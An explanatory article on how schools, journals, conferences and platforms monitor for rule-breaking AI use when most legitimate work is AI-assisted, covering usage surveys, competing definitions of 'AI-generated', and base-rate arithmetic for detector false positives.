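# Monitoring for illegitimate AI involvement when most legitimate work is AI-assisted

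## AI assistance as the normal way of working

Schools, publishers, scientific conferences, online platforms and regulators monitor for illegitimate AI involvement, meaning uses of artificial intelligence that break a rule or a promise, or that deceive someone entitled to know about them. Examples include a student who hands in a chatbot's essay on a course that forbids it, and a scientist who agrees to review a colleague's paper and submits a chatbot's opinion of it. Such cases have become hard to pick out because, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have come to use the same software for a great deal of work that breaks no rule.

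Most of that software relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to continue a passage or answer a request a word or so at a time. Institutions have several ways to find out or disclose where people have used one. A detector is software that estimates from a finished text alone whether an AI system wrote it. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system puts into content as it makes it, so that other software can find it later. A label is a notice to the audience that content was made or altered with AI, and a declaration is an author's own statement of how they used AI. Work is AI-assisted if a person made it and used an AI system for some part, however small. It is AI-generated if an AI system mainly produced it, though rules and studies differ on where the boundary lies.

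### How common AI help has become

Among students AI help is close to universal. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, reported the answers of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, whom the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, polled in December 2025. Of these students 94% had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, against 89% in the 2025 survey and just over half in the 2024 one. HEPI asked both what students had done and what they thought acceptable:

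| Use of AI in preparing assessed work | Have ever done it | Consider it acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Having an AI assistant explain concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising a relevant article | 49% | 50% |
| Getting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring one's thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

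The 94% covers every use in the table and a few others. It counts students who have *ever* done any of these things, so it tells us little about the share of essays that involve AI. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to explain standard deviation counts the same as someone who has it draft every assignment. Only a minority of students paste in unedited AI text, the use closest to paying someone else to write the essay, though the share rose from 3% to 8% to 12% over the three surveys. The 12% may be too low, because students who worry about being accused of cheating may not be candid with a pollster. The risk of such an accusation was the reason students most often gave for holding back from AI (42% chose it).

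Usage logs record how people use AI without relying on them to report it honestly. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated tools to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic, and found that writing was the main use at work. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to work on text they had supplied, such as by editing, critiquing or translating it, rather than to write new text from scratch. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, cite this finding as a reason to treat AI involvement in reviewing as a spectrum from light polishing to complete generation.

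The two-thirds figure may include requests to change text that the user didn't write, since people also paste in other people's emails and articles. It also counts translation as changing a text, even though the model chooses every word of the result. According to *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the research, the sample was 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, so it excludes accounts that employers buy for their staff. Chat logs also show only what someone requested, not whether they then handed the result to a teacher, an editor or nobody.

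Nobody has logs of AI use for published research, so researchers look for traces of it in the vocabulary. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 marker words, such as *delves* and *potential*, whose use had jumped once LLMs became popular, across 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency in 2018–2022 and extended the line to estimate how often authors would have used the word in 2025 without LLMs.

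The step from word counts to a share of papers is short. Let *β* be the share of papers that had LLM help, *h* the share of unaided papers that contain the word, and *m* the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain it. The share of all papers containing the word is then

*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*, which gives *β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

*m* can't be observed, but it is at most 1, so *β* must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025 the word *these* appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the straight line predicted 33%. The lower bound is therefore 0.17 / 0.67, or about 0.25, which means at least a quarter of abstracts had LLM help. A single word gives a weak lower bound because many LLM-edited abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for groups of marker words, counting a paper if it contained any word in the group. With the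 right group, nearly every LLM-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so *m* is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true share. On simulated data, where they knew the true share, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

By this method, the share of papers with LLM vocabulary somewhere in the main text was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. For random 255-word stretches of text, the December figure was 68% in the Discussion section, where authors interpret their results, and 32% in the Methods section. The calculation does not distinguish a paper whose author asked an LLM to improve the grammar from one that an LLM drafted.

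Other estimates are far lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), which drew together earlier studies across many fields, put the share at around 10% of papers published in 2024. Much of the disagreement comes from how studies calculate the share. Several earlier studies used the gap *q* − *h*, which equals the true share only if every LLM-assisted paper contains the word and no unaided paper does. Others tried to measure *m* by having LLMs write sample texts, but the result depends on the models and prompts chosen. Two such studies of the same computer-science abstracts arrived at 18% and 35% for this reason. The higher figures fit better with what scientists report about their own use. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used LLMs for help with writing.

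The weakest part of Holzwarth and colleagues' own method is its straight-line projection. Writers who read LLM prose every day may pick up its vocabulary without using an LLM, which would raise the estimate, while others now avoid words known to be typical of LLMs, which would lower it. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both effects to be small compared with that of direct LLM editing, but they acknowledge that the projection becomes less reliable with each year after 2022.

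Another way to count AI use is to run a detector over a set of documents, but the results can misclassify permitted editing as full AI authorship. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on peer reviews whose origin they knew. Every detector classed some AI-polished reviews, which a person had written and an LLM had then edited for language, as AI-generated.

The shift has gone further in software, at least at the companies that build the models. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told US securities regulators in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Montoro notes that the company did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole batch of changes, and did not say what share of Claude's code goes into use without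 human revision. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that volume, engineers who typed as much code by hand as they did in 2024 would account for only about 2% of the total.

An earlier argument about the same company shows how much the definition matters. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and he later said that this had come true inside Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this, estimating that Claude wrote about half of the lines that engineers merged (accepted into a shared code base). Counting all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away, would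 bring the share closer to 90%. On the stricter measure of merged code, Claude's share rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic has also tried to distinguish work that Claude helps with from work that it leads. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company does about 90% of its research and development in "collaboration" with Claude, which handles large chunks of work under close human direction. Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, completing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it is not a typical employer, but the tools have spread well beyond it. Its study of how people use Claude Code, its programming tool,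 reported that AI coding agents were active in more than twice the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, as in late 2025.

### Why "was AI used?" no longer settles the matter

When few people used LLMs, a trace of one was at least a reason to look more closely. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that one in five biomedical papers had such a trace in 2023, and that about eight in nine did by December 2025.

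A perfect test for whether students had ever used AI for assessed work would flag 94 of every 100 undergraduates, based on HEPI's figures. Of those 94, 12 would have pasted AI text directly into an assignment, but even they may not have broken a rule, because some courses now encourage or require AI use. Some of the other 82 may have broken one by having an LLM draft an essay and then rewording it, or by asking for ideas in an assignment that was supposed to be entirely their own.

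Whether AI involvement is illegitimate depends not only on how someone made a piece of work, but also on which rule applied, what the author promised and what the audience had a right to expect. Saha and colleagues describe two common kinds of policy in peer review. The International Conference on Machine Learning barred reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, while the International Conference on Learning Representations, for its 2026 meeting, let them use LLMs to paraphrase and correct the grammar of reviews they had written themselves. A reviewer who writes a careful critique and has a chatbot fix the English would violate only the first policy, even if the submitted text were the same under both.

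The amount of AI used in a piece of work is also a poor guide to whether the use was legitimate. Anthropic's engineers have Claude write most of their code with their employer's approval, whereas a candidate who gets a single answer from AI on a phone during a closed exam has cheated. Students often cannot tell what is allowed. In the HEPI survey, 37% agreed that their institution encourages them to use AI and 36% disagreed. For every use in the table, even having a concept explained, fewer than two-thirds of students approved.

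Treating traces of AI as suspicious also raises a fairness problem. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that LLMs helped with 37% of 2025 papers from countries where most people speak English natively, and 72% of papers from other countries. They sorted papers by the first author's institution, which is only a rough proxy for that author's first language. Still, an editor who treated LLM vocabulary as a warning sign would question authors from South Korea (85%) about three times as often as authors from Britain (28%), and many of those questioned would have used an LLM only to correct their English.

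Institutions still have to ask how AI was used. A university vouches for what its graduates can do, and a journal editor needs to know that a reviewer actually read the manuscript. Holzwarth and colleagues welcome LLMs as a way over the language barrier, but they also cite evidence of a rising rate of invented references and warn that LLMs can be used for outright scientific fraud. The difficulty for institutions is that most of their tools supply evidence of AI use, which now appears in both honest and dishonest work.

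Asking whether someone used AI still works where people have agreed to do without it. Stephenson and Armstrong describe universities where some assessments exclude AI in order to develop and test traditional skills, while others include it by design. They recommend offering both. In an AI-free assessment, as under a conference's complete ban, proof that someone used an LLM is proof that they broke the rule. Unaided writing was also still the norm in British biomedical papers from 2025, most of which showed no sign of LLM help, but an author who used an LLM had not necessarily broken any journal's rule.

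## What "AI-generated" and "AI-manipulated" can mean

Any rule short of a complete ban on AI has to distinguish the uses it permits from those it forbids. Rule-writers usually do this with the terms "AI-generated" and "AI-manipulated", which have no agreed meaning. The distinction could depend on who produced the words, what share of them a model wrote, who supplied the ideas, whether AI changed the meaning of existing content, whether a person has checked the work and takes responsibility for it, or whether the work misleads its audience. These criteria require different evidence and often lead to different conclusions about the same piece of work.

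### What each test needs, and where it fails

In its simplest sense, "AI-generated" means that a model produced the words. A chat log or a set of drafts can show this, while a detector can only estimate it from the style of the finished text. This definition wrongly includes a paragraph that a Korean biologist writes in Korean and has a model translate into English, since every claim in it is the biologist's own. It also wrongly excludes an essay in which a student restates a chatbot's entire argument in their own words.

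Since many texts mix human and AI writing, a rule might instead limit the share that a model wrote. That share depends on what one counts. If a model replaces five words in each of the 12 sentences of a 300-word paragraph, it has written 20% of the words but altered 100% of the sentences. The dispute over Claude's share of Anthropic's code was also mainly about what to count. A share also gives every word the same weight. Changing "may cause" to "causes" alters a tiny fraction of a medical paper but could be its most serious error. Researchers have finer measures of how heavily AI has edited a text, but these also depend on the wording, so an author can lower the score by keeping a chatbot's argument and rewriting its sentences.

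In scholarship and teaching, the ideas usually matter more than the wording. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, told its 2025 reviewers that they could use LLMs for paraphrasing and proofreading "but not for the content" of a review (quoted by Saha and colleagues). To enforce this, an organiser has to know what the reviewer thought before using the model, and only notes, a chat log or the reviewer's own account can show that. Even the reviewer may lose track of which ideas were their own. Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish a review could add new points if the prompt included the paper under review or lacked an instruction to preserve the content. People have always taken ideas from colleagues and books, so whoever writes the rule also has to decide why a chatbot's suggestion is different.

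The philosopher Lavinia Marin (2026), in *Recognizing LLM-generated ideas*, argues that journals which let authors "polish" a paper with an LLM also end up admitting the model's ideas, because a reader can't tell a polished paper from one whose design and interpretation came from a model. Marin lists signs of LLM reasoning, such as vague claims that nobody has studied a subject comprehensively and references to a literature that the paper never names. These signs help identify a weak paper, but they are poor evidence of where it came from. Marin's own explanation is that models picked up these habits from published papers, which would mean that human authors had them first.

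"Manipulated" implies an original, so the natural test for "AI-manipulated" is whether AI changed what existing content conveys. The exception for "standard editing" in the EU's labelling law rests partly on this idea. To apply the test, a checker needs both versions and a view of what the content was supposed to show. Content that AI made from scratch has no original, and even when there is one, the checker often doesn't have it. The type of edit isn't enough to show whether the content is misleading. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) lists removing crowds from a scene among the tasks that creative workers have done with computers for years. Removing tourists from a film scene misleads nobody, but removing half the marchers from a news photograph of a protest misleads its viewers.

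A rule could also require only that a person has checked the work and takes responsibility for it, whatever tools were used. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026), a computer-science paper, states that its authors used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic for writing assistance, verified all the AI-assisted content and take full responsibility. Readers can't see whether such checking took place, though errors sometimes reveal that it didn't. An invented reference, for example, shows that nobody looked it up, whether a model or a person wrote it. The rule is least useful where the work is supposed to demonstrate someone's ability. A student who checks a chatbot's essay line by line and takes responsibility for it would satisfy the rule, but the university still wouldn't know whether the student can write one.

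The test of whether the work misleads its audience comes closest to the reason for having a rule at all. Applying it takes evidence about what the audience believed, whether it mattered to them, and whether they had a right to know. Disclosing AI use does not always remove the deception. *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, by the mathematician Sophie Huiberts, describes popso, a program for solving optimisation problems that its developer built with AI and advertised as "written from scratch". According to Huiberts, comments Claude left in the code show that it used existing solvers as a direct reference. A notice that AI wrote the program would not have corrected the impression that it was written from scratch.

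### One paragraph with six histories

To see how the tests diverge, suppose a scientist submits a 300-word paragraph to a journal that lets authors use AI to edit language but not to supply content. The scientist declares nothing, and the journal's rule does not mention translation. The paragraph could have come about in six ways:

- The scientist wrote it unaided.
- The scientist wrote it and a spell-checker corrected three words.
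- The scientist wrote it and a model polished it, replacing 60 words.
- The scientist wrote it in another language and a model translated it.
- A model expanded it from the scientist's notes, which ran to 72 words. This is the ratio in Saha and colleagues' experiment, where models turned an average of 163 words of key points into reviews of 679 words.
- A model generated it from a one-line request, and the scientist then replaced half the words.

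| History | Who produced the words? | Model's share of the words | Who supplied the ideas? | Did AI change the meaning? | Has a person checked it? | Are readers misled? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | Scientist | 0% | Scientist | No AI involved | Scientist knows what they meant, but may have facts wrong | No |
| Spell-checked | Scientist | 1% at most | Scientist | Only if a correction picked the wrong word | As above | No |
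| AI-polished | Mostly scientist | 20% | Scientist | Shouldn't have; a comparison of drafts would show | Only if the scientist reread it against the draft | No, the rule allows it |
| Machine-translated | Model | 100% | Scientist | Shouldn't have; needs someone who reads both languages | Only if the scientist reads English well | Debatable |
| Expanded from notes | Mostly model | At least 76% | Scientist for the main points, model for the rest | Probably, by adding to it | Only if the scientist checked each addition | Yes, if the additions have content |
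| Generated, then edited | Both | 50% | Mostly model | No original to compare | Editing shows reading, not checking | Yes |

Limiting how much of the text a model may write would give perverse results here. If the journal banned paragraphs that were more than half model-written, it would reject the translation, even though every idea in it is the scientist's, and accept the edited chatbot paragraph, which contains few of the scientist's ideas.

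The expanded paragraph is the hardest to classify. Saha and colleagues counted expanded reviews as violations of a polishing-only rule because the prompt told the model to elaborate and gave it the paper to draw on. They acknowledge the argument that a model in this position only stitches a person's points into prose, which would make the result a polished text, and they wrote that "mixed" was the best description. The dispute is about what the extra 228 words contribute. If the notes read "sample too small, effect may not replicate" and the model supplies only grammar and connecting phrases, it has helped with wording. If it adds that the sample excluded older patients, it has contributed a criticism the scientist may never have considered.

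### When the model supplies the ideas

Polishing-only rules assume that people have the ideas and may get help with the words. Some recent research reverses this. On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the network's size, without using random choices. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls finding such an algorithm a huge problem that had been open for decades. He quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case the model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers then carefully verified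 the argument, simplified it and clarified it.

The paper's ideas are almost entirely AI-generated, but its wording may be largely human, since the authors reworked the presentation. A detector that correctly identified the prose as human would not show where the algorithm came from. The paper would seriously breach a rule that allows AI only for polishing, yet it is hard to identify anyone it wrongs. The authors checked the work, put their names to it and told readers how it came about, and the proof is no less valid because it came from a model. In a doctoral examination, the same division of labour could be misconduct, because the university is assessing whether the candidate can find such ideas.

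Many cases fall between this one and ordinary polishing. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, also used it to improve the writing, and verified the correctness and originality of everything. "Discussions" could mean that the model proposed an approach and the people saw that it would work, or the reverse. The HYBRID paper lists four models to this paper's one, but only for help with writing, so the number of models listed doesn't show how much of the thinking they did.

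Huiberts considers such statements far too short. In her view, saying that a model proved certain lemmas assigns credit but doesn't describe a method, and a paper that relied on an LLM for its proofs should have a methods section, perhaps a page long, on how the authors used it. Readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true don't need this section, because they can check the proof. It matters more to readers who want to judge what the authors contributed or learn what the models can do.

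### Why the finished text cannot settle every case

Suppose two students hand in identical paragraphs that they typed themselves. The first came up with the argument, while the second got it from a chatbot and wrote it up from memory. If their course forbids taking ideas from AI, only the second student broke the rule. Any test based only on the text, however sophisticated, must give both paragraphs the same result, so it will be wrong about one of the students.

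Two people almost never write the same 300 words independently, so wording can give some evidence of who produced a text. A model's word choices can leave statistical traces, and a longer text contains more of them. Wording is much less useful for the other tests. If a person writes up a chatbot's idea, the wording may be unaffected. A correct reference doesn't show whether the author looked it up or the model happened to get it right. Permission to use AI depends on the course or the journal, so it can't be determined from the text, however long.

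*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) begins with a more common pair of students. One makes their own claims and uses an LLM to refine the language, and the other has the LLM produce the whole draft with no original analysis. Commercial detectors often flag both. This is partly a weakness of today's detectors, because the two essays differ and a better tool might tell more such pairs apart. But even a detector that recognised a model's prose perfectly could not distinguish between the students who typed identical paragraphs.

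The text alone can still settle some cases. If an exam forbids all AI and a candidate's answer ends with a chatbot's offer to make it shorter, the examiner needs little other evidence. But an investigator enforcing a rule about ideas or checking will usually need evidence from outside the text, such as drafts, logs or a conversation with the author.

### Three definitions in use

The US Copyright Office, Amazon's self-publishing service and the Steam game store have each had to define what counts as AI-generated. The Copyright Office denies legal protection to the part of a work that meets its definition, whereas Amazon and Steam allow AI-generated material but require sellers to disclose it.

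In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes between AI that assists a human creator and AI that stands in for human creativity. The same system can do either, depending on how someone uses it. A work keeps its copyright protection if its author uses AI to copy-edit it, or to brainstorm and then refers to the output without incorporating it. Given how current systems work, prompts alone do not make someone an author. The Office compares prompting to a joint authorship case in which a court held that commissioning a sculpture and giving the artist detailed directions did not make someone a joint author, because those contributions were ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

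For mixed works, copyright covers the human part. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office registered the text and the human selection and arrangement of material, but not the images generated by the AI system Midjourney. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount. On 2 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling against copyright for an AI-made image (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The claimant had described the image as the work of a computer acting autonomously, so the ruling does not settle how much human involvement is enough for copyright. That uncertainty gives companies a reason to record how they make things. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* (2026) describes businesses that now document what their engineers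 contribute to AI-written software.

Amazon defines AI-generated text more strictly. As of late November 2026, Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for Kindle Direct Publishing count text, images and translations as AI-generated if an AI tool created them, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Content is AI-assisted if the author created it and used AI to edit, refine or check it, or used AI for ideas and then wrote the text personally. Publishers must tell Amazon about AI-generated content but not about AI-assisted content. *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (Cader, 2023) reported the same wording in September 2023. Under this definition, Amazon doesn't have to decide how much editing makes a generated chapter a person's own work, but an author who rewrites nine-tenths of a generated chapter is in the same category as one who changes nothing.

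Steam's AI disclosure rules depend on what reaches the player. Valve, which runs the store, reworded its disclosure form for developers in January 2026. The new form, as quoted by GosuGamers, concerns AI content that ships with a game and "is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and localisation (translating and adapting a game for other countries). Developers must also disclose content that AI generates during play. Efficiency gains from AI tools are "not the focus", and Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* (2026) takes this to mean that code helpers need no disclosure. However, in March 2026 Valve's *Content Survey* page still included code in its definition of content made with the help of AI during development.

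Applied to the same uses of AI, the three definitions lead to different results, and some of them are unclear:

| Use of AI | Does US copyright still protect the work? | Disclose to Amazon? | Disclose on Steam? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polishing the author's own text | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Brainstorming, with the author writing the text | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Translating the author's text | Case by case | Yes | Yes |
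| Expanding the author's notes | Where the author's own expression is still perceptible | Yes, if the tool created the text | Yes |
| Generating text that the author then edits | Only the author's creative changes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing program code | Case by case | Rule covers only text, images and translations | No on the form, yes in the documentation |

Copyright law and Amazon's rule both place little weight on where ideas come from. A novelist could take an entire plot from a chatbot, write the book themselves and owe Amazon no disclosure. By contrast, polishing-only rules for peer review allow a model to rephrase every sentence but not to contribute a single criticism. The rules differ because copyright protects expression, while an editor wants an expert's judgement of a paper. A definition of "AI-generated" taken from one setting therefore won't necessarily catch the same conduct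 in another.

Valve's definition comes closest to a test of what the audience would want to know, but the audience does not fully accept it. PC Gamer reported on a GamesIndustry.biz survey in which 88.4% of games workers thought Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI, and almost half disagreed with the January change. Players are divided too. Game Industry Library described a mid-2026 survey of about 3,800 committed Steam fans, in which 56% wanted developers to disclose AI coding tools. Committed fans may care more than the average customer, but a developer who follows the form exactly can still omit something most of them wanted to know.

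## How base rates decide what a flag is worth

Once an institution has decided what it forbids, it can run a test, such as a detector, on everything it receives and investigate what the test flags. It needs to know the predictive value, which is the share of flagged items that broke the rule. Test makers usually publish the detection rate, which is the share of violations that the test flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent items that it flags. To calculate the predictive value from these, the institution also needs the base rate, which is the share of all items that break the rule.

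People who monitor computer networks face the same problem, because intrusions are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones even when the false alarm rate is small. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this argument to a paper on intrusion detection that Stefan Axelsson published in 2000. Monitoring for AI misuse has a further complication, because detectors flag innocent authors who used AI and innocent authors who didn't at very different rates.

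### Three groups of authors

Suppose that a share *m* of authors used AI illegitimately, a share *a* used it legitimately, and the remaining share *h* worked unaided. A test flags a fraction *t* of the first group, *f*ₐ of the second and *f*ₕ of the third. Flagged violators then make up *m·t* of all authors, and the predictive value is

*m·t* / (*m·t* + *a·f*ₐ + *h·f*ₕ).

We assume *m* = 5%. The true figure is unknown and must vary between settings, but 5% is plausible. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of students who use generative AI commit misconduct with it, and assumes 1% or 5% for the narrower offence of copying an AI's answers throughout an assignment. We also assume *t* = 98% and *f*ₕ = 0, which are close to the commercial detector Pangram's results on fully AI-generated and unaided peer reviews in a test by Saha and colleagues.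 Two published figures for *f*ₐ differ widely. Pangram flagged 3.1% of the AI-polished reviews in that study, and 64% of the lightly rewritten abstracts in a test by Karr and colleagues.

Of 10,000 authors, 500 are violators, and the detector flags 490 of them. If another 500 authors used AI legitimately and *f*ₐ is 3.1%, the detector also flags about 16 of those, so the predictive value is 490 / 506, or 97%. If 8,500 authors used AI legitimately, it flags about 264 of them and the predictive value drops to 65%. If *f*ₐ is 64%, it flags 320 legitimate users in the first case and 5,440 in the second.

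| Legitimate AI-assisted authors | Unaided authors | Predictive value if *f*ₐ = 3.1% | Predictive value if *f*ₐ = 64% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% | 97% | 60% |
| 45% | 50% | 78% | 15% |
| 85% | 10% | 65% | 8% |

The detector and the number of violators are the same in every row. Only the mix of innocent authors changes, as more of them move from the unaided group, which the detector never flags, to the AI-assisted group, which it sometimes flags. This raises the false positive rate across all innocent authors from 0.2% to 2.8% using the lower figure, and from 3% to 57% using the higher one. A rate measured on essays written before ChatGPT describes only the unaided group, which is shrinking.

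The 98% detection rate is generous because it assumes that violators submit a model's text unchanged. Some will reword it, and others will take only the ideas. If the detector misses half of the violators it would otherwise have caught, the 65% in the table falls to 48%, even though the detector flags no more innocent people. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) point out in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that tests on people who don't try to evade a detector overstate its detection rate most for the people an institution most wants to catch.

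### When AI use is rare, and when it is nearly universal

Critics of detectors make two arguments from base rates. They sound alike but apply under opposite conditions.

When few people use AI, most flags for "AI was used" may be false. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of human-written ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 of those and 495 human-written essays, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are correct. At 90%, which is nearer to how common some AI involvement has become, the same arithmetic gives 99.4%. The argument that most flags are false therefore weakens as AI use spreads.

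When most essays involve AI, a detector's flag is almost certainly right that AI was used, but it is almost worthless as a sign of wrongdoing. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 essays involved AI and that 500 of those broke a rule. The detector flags 95% of the essays that involved AI, whether or not the use was allowed, and 5% of the rest. It will flag 8,600 essays, of which 475 broke the rule. That is 5.5%, compared with 5% if essays were picked at random.

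Both sides make mistakes when they confuse the two arguments. Suppose a company receives complaints that people were accused after using AI to polish their prose. If it responds by citing its tiny false positive rate on human writing, it has addressed only the first argument, about whether AI was used. When nearly everyone uses AI, a critic who says that most flags are false is probably right if that means the flagged people did nothing wrong, but probably wrong if it means they didn't use AI.

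Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia treat "an AI wrote this" and "this broke the rule" as separate hypotheses for the same reason. In their example, one reviewer writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English, which most conferences allow. Another breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot, but then writes every word of the review personally. A detector would be more likely to flag the first reviewer. Schnell divides the path to an accusation into four steps: the text resembles AI output, AI produced it, a particular student used AI, and that student broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence, and a detector can help with only the first one or two.

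### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence turns up when a claim is true than when it is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 that an author broke the rule. In the bottom row of the table, with *f*ₐ at 3.1%, the detector flags 98% of violators and 2.8% of everyone else, a ratio of about 35. A flag therefore raises the odds to 35 to 19, or the 65% found above. With *f*ₐ at 64%, the ratio is only 1.7, and a flag raises the odds to 1.7 to 19, or 8%.

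As the share of unaided authors approaches zero, the likelihood ratio for wrongdoing falls towards *t* / *f*ₐ, which is 32 with the lower published figure for *f*ₐ and 1.5 with the higher. With *f*ₕ at zero, the detector never flags unaided work, so the ratio for "AI was used" stays infinite in every row.

Rare misuse therefore weakens a flag by lowering the prior odds, which the likelihood ratio multiplies, while widespread legitimate use weakens it by lowering the ratio itself. The first effect alone can be severe. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates it for COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its flags for violent reoffending have a likelihood ratio of 4.3, so they are right 47% of the time where the base rate is 17.3%, and would be right 8% of the time where it is 2%.

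Schnell notes that when a detector shows an instructor "98% AI-generated", the number could be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how many sentences look AI-written, rather than a predictive value. Even if it is a probability, it depends on the mix of human and AI texts that the maker used to calibrate the detector, which may be very different from the mix in the instructor's class.

### Testing the same person many times

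A student who never breaks a rule can still be falsely flagged on any assignment, so the risk grows with each one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* assignments is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the false positive rate for that student's work. Over 40 assignments, a rate of 1% gives a 33% chance and a rate of 0.1% gives 4%. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) put a degree at 70 essays, for which a 1% rate gives a 50.5% chance. False flags also add up across a large institution. *Accused* (2023) applied the 0.02% false positive rate claimed by the detector company Copyleaks to a university of 20,000 students with 20 assignments each, which produces 80 false flags a year.

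Correlated errors change who gets false flags, but not how many there are. At a 1% false positive rate, 1,000 innocent students with 40 assignments each will receive about 400 false flags. If errors are independent, about 330 students are flagged, most of them just once, and only about one innocent student in 20,000 gets five or more flags. At the other extreme, the detector might misread every essay by ten students whose style resembles a model's and make no mistakes about the other 990. Those ten would each have 40 false flags, and a committee that assumed independence would take even five as near-proof of guilt.

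*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some clustering of false positives. Suppose a tenth of students write so much like a model that any test's flag rate on their work is within five percentage points of its flag rate on AI text. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must then flag at least 75% of these students' work, so the false positive rate across all students is at least 7.5%, even if no other student is flagged. If the university requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI text.

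Garland says these figures only illustrate the trade-off, and the tenth looks far too high for unaided writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found a setting at which Pangram caught over 98% of AI text while flagging 0.1% of human text. By Garland's inequality, that is possible only if no more than about 0.1% of writers come that close to a model. The human texts in the study were novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés, so the share could be larger for students answering a narrow question.

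The best real data on repeated testing come from university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran detectors on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. For applications made in 2022, too early for much use of ChatGPT, Pangram's broadest setting flagged 2.8% of essays and at least one essay from 11.9% of applicants. If errors were independent, about 13% of applicants would have been flagged, so errors clustered only slightly, if at all. Isley and colleagues also found no higher false positive rate for international applicants. Still, five essays written for one application are a weaker test of clustering than 40 assignments over several years.

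There is better evidence that errors depend on style. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing, and found that the more heavily a text was edited, the more its scores changed. A writer's style usually stays similar from one assignment to the next, so errors that depend on it probably recur.

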